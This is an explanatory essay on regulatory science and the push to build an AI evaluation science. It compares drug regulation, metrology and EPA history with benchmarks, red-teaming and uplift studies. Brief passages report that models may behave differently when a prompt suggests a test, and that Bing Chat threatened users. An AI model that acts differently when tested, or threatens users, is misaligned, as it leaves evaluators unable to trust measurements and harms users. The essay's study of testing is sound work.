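# Regulatory science and the building of an evaluation science for AI regulation

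## What regulatory science is and which bodies now test AI

Regulatory science is science produced or assembled to inform a regulatory decision. For example, a company may feed a new pesticide to rats for two years, or run a drug trial to a plan agreed with an agency. The results may also interest other scientists, but the company does the study so that an official can decide whether to allow the product, ban it or set a limit.

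Governments now want to use tests of AI systems in a similar way. Many researchers propose building an "evaluation science" for AI, modelled on drug regulation and on metrology, the science of measurement. Scholars in science and technology studies, a field that examines how scientific knowledge is made and used, respond that regulatory tests have always involved political judgements, such as which harms to look for and how much proof to require. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a test predicts the outcome people care about, whether testing can rule out a rare harm, and who should produce the evidence.

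### Two meanings of one term

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines regulatory science as the development of new tools, standards and approaches for assessing the safety, efficacy, quality and performance of the products it regulates. Such tools could include a blood marker that reveals kidney damage early or a cell test that replaces an animal test. The FDA's regulatory science programme grew out of a 2004 report on the "critical path" to new medical products, in which the agency argued that basic biology had advanced faster than the methods for judging products. The agency set out a full strategic plan, *Advancing Regulatory Science at FDA*, in 2011.

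The phrase "regulatory science" predates the plan. In *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science*, Nerlich (2014) found several people using it, or something like it, in the second half of the 1980s. A. Alan Moghissi founded an Institute for Regulatory Science in Virginia in 1985. In Japan, Mitsuru Uchiyama wrote in 1987 about a science of steering technical development towards human health. Like the FDA, they meant a discipline that people could practise and get better at.

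Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the work that serves regulators. In her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*, she called it "regulatory science" and contrasted it with ordinary research. Nerlich quotes a later interview in which Jasanoff calls it "a social zone in which a particular kind of knowledge is produced". A sociologist can study how scientists, companies and officials in that zone settle what counts as a fact without having to judge whether the tests are good or bad.

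Liora Salter's rival term, "mandated science", never caught on as widely, but her colleague Ed Levy illustrated it with a useful example. An FDA advisory committee on skin and eye drugs has to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective. Toxicologists can settle the toxicology, and pharmacologists can work out how the body absorbs and clears the drug. But no single discipline can answer the whole question, so each member has to vote on something wider than their own expertise.

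Jasanoff's comparison, which she drew largely from American agencies, runs as follows.

| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Original and significant findings | Findings that bear on a policy decision |
| Producers | Universities | Government and industry |
| Time limits | Open-ended | Statutory deadlines and political pressure |
| Form of publication | Papers in journals | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished |
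| Who reviews the work | Fellow scientists | Auditors, site inspectors, agency peer reviewers, judges, congressional committees |
| To whom it answers | Professional peers | Congress, the courts and the media |

Regulatory science can't require certainty, because of the time limits shown in the table row. A researcher who finds the evidence thin can wait for more, but an official usually has to accept or reject it. Delay is also a decision, since it keeps the drug off the shelf or leaves the chemical in the river. Jasanoff calls the target "serviceable truth", meaning science that is good enough to decide on, and much of her wider argument concerns the advisers who vouch for it.

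### What counts as an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. People in the field use the vocabulary loosely, as Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, warned on a 2025 podcast (transcript in Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). Still, three kinds of test are different enough to distinguish.

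A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is cheap to run and lets anyone compare two models on the same questions, but it can become less useful over time. If the answers leak into a model's training data, a high score may only show that the model was trained on them. And once every model scores 98 percent, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Knight cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, as a benchmark still hard enough to be useful. Newer models already score far higher on it than the first ones did.

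Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. Knight describes it as starting with a broad search, in which testers try many approaches to find weaknesses the developer may have missed. They then probe each weakness hard to see how far it goes, and the developer can use the results to repair it. The testers may be people or other AI models. A successful attack proves that the failure can happen, but testers can conclude little from a failed one, since a more skilful attacker might have succeeded.

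In a human uplift study, researchers give a task to two groups of people, one with the AI system and one without it, and compare how well each group does. Suppose forty novices try to plan a laboratory procedure, half with a web browser and half with a browser and a chatbot. If both groups do equally badly, the chatbot has added little to what the web already offered, even if it scores well on a biology benchmark. Knight calls the danger that an AI system adds beyond existing tools the marginal risk. Methods for measuring it are still unsettled. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking public comments on a draft guide to uplift evaluation until February 22, 2027.

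### From a score to a decision

An official has to make several inferences to get from a test result to a decision, and an American executive order makes them unusually easy to see. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, federal agencies run a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The benchmark is secret, so the numbers below are invented.

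Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 hacking tasks. Its score of 70 percent is a fact about those 200 tasks on that day, but the agencies want to know how the model would do on hacking tasks of that sort in general, which requires a first inference. Executive Gov, reporting on a NIST publication about the statistics of AI testing, describes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and estimated accuracy across a broader population of similar ones. If the 200 tasks were a random draw from that population, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 64 to 76 percent. Benchmark tasks are seldom drawn at random, though. Someone wrote them or collected them because they were available and easy to score, so the real uncertainty is larger by an amount that the confidence interval formula does not give.

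The next inference is from ability to risk, which Knight defines as a composite of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The benchmark measures neither. To conclude that a model that solves 70 percent of such tasks would help criminals break into hospitals, an analyst must also assume that attackers will get hold of the model, that its safeguards won't stop them, that real networks resemble the test networks, and that the hospitals won't have used the same model to fix their weaknesses first. Each assumption might be true, but the evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than the score.

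Suppose the NSA's director sets the threshold at 75 percent. The model's score of 70 falls short, but the interval around it includes 75, so the director must decide whether to go by the best estimate or the upper end. A cautious director would use the upper end, which would sometimes mean designating a harmless model. One who worried more about slowing down American companies would use the best estimate and sometimes miss a dangerous model. More data would narrow the interval, but the director would still have to choose between the two errors.

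The last step is to decide what happens once a model is designated. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A different government could ban the model outright on the basis of the same score, risk estimate and threshold. On Levy's drug committee, too, specialists could check the parts, but someone still had to make the overall judgement.

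### The American testers

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, runs an AI testing centre that has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and set it up in February 2024. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following Trump's decision to call AI "Super Intelligence". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) covered that decision at the end of September.

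Through all this, the centre's legal position has barely changed, and it cannot require anything of a company. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's work as voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The centre needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI consented in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements that dated from 2024. The centre can test open-weight models without consent or private access because their developers have published the trained models for anyone to download. CAISI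 evaluated two such models from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, in 2026.

The centre is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year and reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Officials there have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, and this has started a dispute about independence.

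The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, argues that the voluntary system already works as licensing. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch in July 2026. This is decent evidence that a request from Washington can influence a leading lab. It is weaker evidence of licensing, because OpenAI could have refused without breaking the law, which would not be true under a licensing rule.

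The White House also has a nonbinding accord with the leading labs. On December 3, 2026, its task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, though this commitment is still voluntary.

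### Britain and the international network

The UK set up the first of these institutes in 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In early 2025 the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. According to the Associated Press, its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, which would make it roughly $80 million a year. In the June 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Knight described AISI as a research body with no part in legislation and no regulatory role. By that description, it can ask a developer for early access to a model but cannot require it.

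Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It was the third body to drop "safety" from its name within a year. Knight said that she had seen no shift in what the institutes worked on, though she was speaking before the American and international changes.

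The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network as a body that compares methods and has just finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. The network has no authority over companies, so following its guidance is voluntary. Some members have slightly more legal standing in their own countries. South Korea's institute, for example, was due to evaluate models under a national AI law from 2026, with other bodies handling enforcement.

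### The European exception

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is the one member that Knight counted as a regulator. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office may require information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

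Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the EU AI Office conduct evaluations after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office may also commission evaluations from independent experts, and access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that refusing a request for information is itself an offence, and that the rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. OpenAI can therefore decline a test by CAISI without penalty but could be fined for refusing one by the office.

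In practice, the office still prefers to talk with providers first. Staff discuss a provider's risk assessments with it in technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" and expected to intensify after August. Unlike a company talking to CAISSI, a company in such a dialogue knows what the office can do if the talks fail.

Some members of Congress want to close that gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would put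 government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

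## The case for modelling AI evaluation on drug regulation and measurement science

A regulator that could block a model, as all three bills in Congress propose, would need test results strong enough to justify doing so. The researchers who want an evaluation science agree that most of today's AI tests fall short. But they point out that other industries also had to build their testing regimes, usually after a crisis, and they think AI can borrow what worked.

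### Lessons from other industries

Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, called for a "science of evals" in January 2024. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, who come from universities and from companies that build the models, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, developed the idea more fully in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025). They expect a science to have theories that yield testable hypotheses and instruments that give consistent results which carry over to other settings, and they expect scientists to keep refining those instruments.

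When new models outgrow a benchmark, often within months, benchmark builders publish another. Nothing in this process requires anyone to check whether a high score on the old one predicted good performance in a hospital or a law firm.

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from older fields. The first is to measure what happens in the real world. Drug companies test a drug in stages before selling it, and doctors and patients report side effects afterwards. Such reports helped reveal that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most at risk. AI evaluators have mostly studied the model alone. By December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 percent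 considered the wider context. Those shares may have risen in the three years since, but tests with human participants are still slow and expensive.

Another lesson is to keep revising both the instrument and the idea of what it should measure. Car regulators first focused on bad drivers, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their example for AI. A tester can check a model's answers for factual errors, but finding out whether anyone believes them requires an experiment with people, and finding out how far they spread requires a study of social networks.

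The last lesson is to fund institutions. Running Stanford's HELM benchmark suite once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours on high-end chips. Car safety is an example of what sustained investment might achieve. The US road safety agency estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, though this was due to seat belts, airbags and the laws that made manufacturers fit them as well as to testing.

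Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this approach. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular disease, but a general-purpose model can write a sermon or debug a payroll system, so it's hard to say what a test should cover.

### Qualifying a test for one use

The FDA's procedure for "qualifying" biomarkers avoids part of this problem because it fixes the purpose of the test and leaves the purpose of the product open. A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as a protein in urine. A company can argue for a biomarker within a single drug application, or a group of companies and researchers can ask the agency to qualify it. Once the agency does, any drug developer can rely on the biomarker for the accepted purpose without arguing the case again.

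Applicants who want the FDA to accept a biomarker first explain what need it meets. They then define its context of use, meaning the specific purpose and conditions for which they want it accepted. The FDA asks for evidence suited to that context, and for more of it where a wrong reading would do more harm. A surrogate endpoint, which a trial measures in place of the outcome that matters, needs especially strong evidence.

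A regulator may accept a measurement for only a narrow use, as the FDA has done with markers of kidney damage. Doctors usually check for kidney damage by measuring creatinine in the blood, but creatinine often rises only after considerable damage. In 2008 the FDA accepted seven urine markers that detect damage earlier, for use in rat studies. It didn't qualify a panel of six urine markers for people until 2018, and then only for early trials in healthy volunteers. That decision doesn't cover using the panel to diagnose hospital patients.

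A hacking benchmark could go through the same steps. In the table, the right-hand column is an invented example.

| | Kidney panel | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The standard blood marker rises late | Human experts can't test every new model for weeks |
| Context of use | Early trials in healthy volunteers, for drugs that might harm the kidney, alongside standard markers | Deciding which text models may skip expert testing, with named tools, a fixed computing budget and safeguards off |
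| Evidence | The laboratory method is repeatable, and levels rise in patients whose medicine injures the kidney | Repeat runs agree, and scores on earlier models match what expert testing found |
| Uses not covered | Diagnosing patients | Proving that a model is safe, or ranking developers |

The evidence row would be the hardest to fill. Suppose experts had fully tested 30 earlier models, and the benchmark would have let 18 of them skip that testing. If one of those 18 was dangerous, the benchmark was wrong about under 6 percent of the models it cleared. With so few models, though, the 95 percent confidence interval extends up to 27 percent. The next model may also differ from all 30.

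Speed is another problem. Ten years passed between the FDA's decision on rats and its decision on people, while AI companies release new models every few months. A qualified AI test would probably need an expiry date and a stock of unpublished questions. Even so, a stated context of use would stop the common abuse of running a test for one purpose and quoting its score for another. According to UK AISI, France's AI institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it.

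### Medical devices that use AI

In medicine, tests of AI already lead to binding decisions. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Before selling such a device in the US, the maker must state its intended use and, for most products on the list, get the FDA's authorisation.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease and were photographed with one particular camera. An official could decide from the test results with little further inference, because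 the people in the study resembled the future patients and the software performed one task.

Most devices on the list took an easier route, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 devices and found that 126 had been tested only retrospectively, on data that hospitals had already collected. It found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93 of the 130. This matters because software can do worse at a hospital with different scanners or patients. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 226. The FDA may have seen unpublished data on some of these, but outsiders can't check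 it.

A government that copied device regulation would get a working legal procedure, but not necessarily good evidence. One part of the procedure would suit AI models well. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a maker can describe planned software updates in advance, along with the tests each update must pass, and then make them without a new application.

### What AI testing can borrow from metrology

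Metrology, the science of measurement, helps in a different way. Suppose a clinic must keep its vaccines between 2 and 8 °C, and the fridge thermometer reads 7.6. A laboratory has compared the fridge thermometer with a better one and found that the clinic's reads 0.2 degrees low. This comparison is called a calibration, and the better thermometer is a reference standard. Another laboratory has compared the better thermometer with one at a national institute such as NIST, which checks its own against physical fixed points such as 0.01 °C, the temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour can exist together. Metrologists call a result traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations connects it to such a reference.

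Every link adds some uncertainty. Suppose the calibration contributes 0.05 °C, drift since then 0.10 °C, and the position of the probe in the fridge 0.15 °C. If these are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.15²), or about 0.19 °C. Doubling this figure gives a range that should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. The clinic can therefore report 7.8 ± 0.4 °C, which means its vaccines may be too warm even though the display shows 7.6 °C.

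Uncertainty has the clearest counterpart in AI testing. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use "generalized accuracy" to mean a model's accuracy on the wider population of questions like those in a benchmark. That figure can be much less certain than the benchmark score itself. Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 100 questions ten times. It always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its accuracy is 70 percent on either definition. For these 100 questions, the only uncertainty comes from the 20 with inconsistent answers, and the 95 percent interval is about ±1.4 points. For similar questions in general, sampling only 100 questions adds much more uncertainty, and the interval is about ±8 points. More runs would narrow the first interval but barely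 change the second. Halving the second would take about 400 questions.

A rival model that scored 74 percent could therefore be clearly better on this benchmark without being clearly better on similar questions in general. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, describes pairs of real models for which this was true. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate how hard each question was. On one benchmark, a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who used those ratings to pick a "hard" subset could easily pick the wrong questions.

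Hidden test datasets are a partial counterpart to reference standards. NIST has been the national measurement laboratory since 1901 and was evaluating AI in speech, computer vision and robotics long before chatbots. In the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, NIST (2026) describes a platform where outside groups contribute private datasets and NIST runs the models on them. Developers can't train on questions they never see, and NIST tests every model with the same data and scoring. The platform opened in July 2026 with three image-analysis tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. The counterpart is only partial because nobody can certify a model's true hacking ability the way NIST can certify how much carbon a steel sample contains, which gives laboratories a figure to check their equipment against.

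For the same reason, AI testing lacks traceability. Nobody can convert a score on one hacking benchmark into a score on another the way one converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. That may change. Weidinger and colleagues note that early thermometers also disagreed, and that reconciling them taught physicists a good deal about temperature. But physicists could rely on water freezing in much the same way everywhere, whereas hacking ability depends on the networks under attack, which their owners keep changing.

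### Shared methods for running a test

Even without a unit of measurement, evaluators can agree on how to run a test and report it. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers setting an objective, choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Executive Gov, automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and less well where people are part of the process.

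Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too much attention to accuracy. It compares two AI agents with the same accuracy. One always fails on the same tasks, so its owner can avoid using it for them, but the other fails on different tasks each time, which its owner can't plan around. A regulator who saw only accuracy would treat the two agents as equals. The Princeton group ran 14 models more than 500 times and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly. Newer models may be more reliable, but accuracy and reliability are still distinct.

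*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. Its most useful advice concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The network therefore recommends tuning prompts on one part of the benchmark, typically 70 to 80 percent of the questions, and reporting results only from the rest. This makes the reported score less precise. With 200 questions, perhaps 50 remain for the final test, and the 95 percent interval around a score of 70 percent grows from about ±6 points to about ±13. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a larger benchmark could reserve a larger share for the final test.

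The guide also covers calibration. Where another AI model grades the answers, evaluators should check its grades against human judgements on a representative sample. They should also check that the cloud service hasn't supplied a weakened copy of the model, by comparing early results with published scores, including the developer's own. This second check is sensible, but it can make the developer's number the reference, whereas the chain of thermometers used to check the clinic's fridge ends at an institute with no stake in the result.

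Some faults in AI evaluation have no counterpart in thermometry. A model may find the answers online, or behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can report when a model mentions the test in its written reasoning, but they can't conclude that its behaviour was normal just because it didn't mention one.

The guide leaves out red-teaming, most tests of AI agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It can therefore help an official judge whether someone ran a benchmark properly, but not how much weight to give the score. Network members plan to work on agents next.

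### Whether a test measures the right thing

Good procedure doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for NIST's AI centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a developer who claims that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark recorded only how many problems the model got right. The model might have reasoned, or it might have seen similar problems in training. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure, and they treat how to establish it as an open question.

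Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators should learn from social scientists, who have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. They separate four levels that evaluators tend to treat as one. The first is the background concept, which covers the various things people mean by, say, "hacking ability". The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition, which might be "breaking into a well-maintained company network without human help". The third is the measurement instrument, such as 200 tasks and a scoring rule, and the fourth is the measurements it produces.

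Separating the levels shows where a disagreement lies. Two analysts may accept every score and still disagree about whether tricking an employee into revealing a password counts as hacking. More data won't settle that disagreement about the definition. A hospital's security manager may be better placed than a statistician to judge it, and Wallach and colleagues want such people to take part. If the analysts agree on the definition, they can ask whether the 200 tasks cover it. A set with no defended networks would not, however small the error bars on its scores.

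This only partly answers the objection. The framework requires evaluators to write down their definition, so others can challenge it, but it provides no way to decide which definition a regulator should adopt.

### Studies with human participants

Uplift studies avoid some of these problems because researchers observe what people manage to do. They are also the AI tests most like a drug trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies and found that the likeness is limited. The median study had 110 participants. Most of the interviewees worked in the US and only one worked for an AI company, so the findings are weak evidence of how developers run their own studies.

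Unlike a drug, an AI model may change during a trial. Of the nine difficulties that Paskov and colleagues describe, this is the only one they class as native to language models. One practitioner preparing a study of cyberattacks noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. If the update had come halfway through a three-month study, early and late participants would in effect have used different products.

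Control groups are also harder to keep separate than in drug trials. Participants who are supposed to work without the AI system can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the experimental pill. Participants may also share tips with each other. Researchers have to decide what "without AI" means when search engines and code editors have AI built in. The measured uplift looks large if the control group has a weak tool, but it may nearly vanish if the group has last year's chatbot. Researchers also cannot hide from participants that they are talking to a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from participants' expectations.

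Results may also not generalize beyond the study. No one can recruit real bioterrorists, so researchers use students or professionals, whose motives differ. A novice who has never used a chatbot may gain little today but a great deal after six months of practice. A study also has to pick one route to the harm, and finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift by other routes. These limits would be easier to allow for if developers described their studies properly. One interviewee complained that the reports published with new models often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

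The practitioners had remedies for much of this. Researchers can measure participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance the groups, hand out laptops that block chatbots, and offer an amnesty afterwards so that people who cheated will admit it. Several practitioners wanted shared libraries of tasks and agreed conventions for control groups, which a standards body could publish. NIST has at least announced a draft on the subject, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A model that changes mid-study is harder for researchers to deal with alone, because they need the developer to keep one version available and unaltered until the last participant has finished.

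## The case that testing for regulation always involves political judgement

Even with a much better evaluation science, someone would still have to decide what counts as a sound test. Since the 1980s, scholars in science and technology studies have observed experts making such decisions about chemicals and drugs, and have found that they rarely did so on scientific grounds alone, even when everyone involved was competent and honest.

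### An ozone limit and the meaning of "adverse"

Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* is based on close study of two American agencies, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In one case, from the late 1970s, the EPA reviewed the national limit on outdoor ozone, a pollutant in smog that irritates the lungs. The right limit depended partly on what counted as an "adverse health effect". Suppose a jogger's lungs hold 5 percent less air for an afternoon and then recover. A physiologist can measure the loss, but the measurement doesn't settle whether the loss is adverse.

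According to Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, the EPA's official science panel then criticised the data and reasoning behind the agency's proposal, so the agency turned to a second panel under Carl Shy, a scientist with more sympathetic views. The agency also argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a matter of policy, which it could decide without its official advisers. The oil industry sued. The court called the failure to consult the official panel serious but upheld the standard.

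At the next review, EPA staff met the advisory committee at least twice and let it discuss the definition of "adverse" and the method for estimating risk. The committee eventually supported a method that had troubled the earlier panel, partly because the EPA had improved it in the meantime. Jasanoff read the transcripts and concluded that the less hostile discussions had also helped, though a single case can't show how much.

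The EPA's first approach was an example of boundary work, which means labelling some questions as science and others as policy to determine who has authority over them. The agency sometimes used both labels for the same document. In the 1970s, it relied on a set of "cancer principles" to restrict pesticides, as Jasanoff (1992) recounts in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*. Each label would have protected the principles from a different kind of challenge. When the manufacturer Velsicol asked for a review by the National Academy of Sciences, the EPA stressed that the principles were policy, but in legal proceedings over two of Velsicol's pesticides, it asked the judge to accept them as facts.

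A scientific label can also lend authority to a value judgement. In 1989 the EPA's head asked its science advisers to reconsider a staff ranking of environmental problems. Their committee wrote that subjective values always would, and should, influence such a ranking. The journal *Science* still reported the result under the headline "Counting on Science at EPA".

### Who makes regulatory science

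Liora Salter's *Mandated Science* (1988) is about scientists who help to write standards. Salter's definition of mandated science, which Nerlich quotes, includes science that people merely interpret for public policy. A standards committee can therefore do mandated science without running experiments, by choosing which studies count and turning them into a number or a rule. One scientist told Salter that the work was "screening" rather than science.

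Alan Irwin and colleagues argued in 1997 that regulatory science mixes industrial, government and academic work. For a pesticide, company toxicologists may run the tests, officials write the test guidelines, and university scientists sit on the committee that judges the results. AI evaluation is similarly mixed. Staff at AI companies helped write Weidinger and colleagues' proposal for an evaluation science, and government institutes test models under agreements with the same companies.

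### Risk assessment and risk management

By the early 1980s the EPA needed to show that its science was independent of its politics. It had declined to regulate formaldehyde, a chemical used in plywood, after consulting a "science court" made up mainly of industry experts and its own staff. In 1983 a House investigation revealed a list of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly considered too pro-environment to advise the agency. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, returned that year to restore its reputation.

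The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, distinguished estimating how likely and how serious a harm is (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it (risk management). Congress had asked for the study after critics attacked federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos and other substances. An agency that published its estimate before choosing a policy could more easily answer the charge that it had fitted the science to the policy.

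An assessor has to make assumptions where data run out. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives tumours to 20 percent of rats, and people receive 0.1 units. A straight line from the rat result down to zero gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.1/100, or 200 cases in a million people. If the chemical does nothing below 1 unit, there will be no cases. The rat result fits both assumptions, and distinguishing between them would take tens of thousands of rats. The EPA's default was close to the straight line, partly because the agency preferred overestimating a risk to missing one. That preference is a policy, and it affects the estimate before any manager sees it.

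The Red Book acknowledges that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of these choices, but it still urges agencies to keep assessment and management distinct. It also advises against moving assessment to a separate scientific body. Jasanoff thinks these positions are in tension. But they are defensible, because an agency can state its assumptions openly and keep lobbyists away from the estimate, even if it can't remove every value judgement from it.

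However, openness gave opponents more to dispute with each new principle. The EPA used seven cancer principles against the pesticide DDT in 1972 and seventeen against two other pesticides by 1975. By 1985 a White House office had written thirty-one.

Evidence can still change a default, but someone has to decide when it is strong enough. Industry scientists found that when rats breathed air containing 2 parts per million of formaldehyde, the amount reaching the DNA in their noses was about a quarter of what a straight line from higher exposures predicted. This suggested that the EPA was overstating the risk to people. The agency wanted more validation, and a panel of outside experts agreed, calling the result an "important first step".

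AI evaluators also use defaults. When a model fails every hacking task, an evaluator who worries more about missing a danger will assume that a more skilful tester would have got the model to succeed, and will therefore estimate a higher risk.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers disagree about what governments should do before the evidence is complete. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" to justify "highly committal policy". Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made a related argument for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models.

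In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from ever appearing. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers couldn't learn which technical choices had led to it. A government that needs such evidence before it can require disclosure may wait a long time.

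Casper and colleagues respond by treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They call the burden of mistakenly requiring registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form but less so for an outside assessment that takes weeks of staff time.

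The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In 2025 Bommasani's group, slightly enlarged, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent researchers from legal threats. These are mostly process measures. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model, and more data won't settle that. An American court faced the same question in 1976, when a company challenged the EPA's power to act on imperfect evidence, and ruled that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties".

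### How computing power became a legal category

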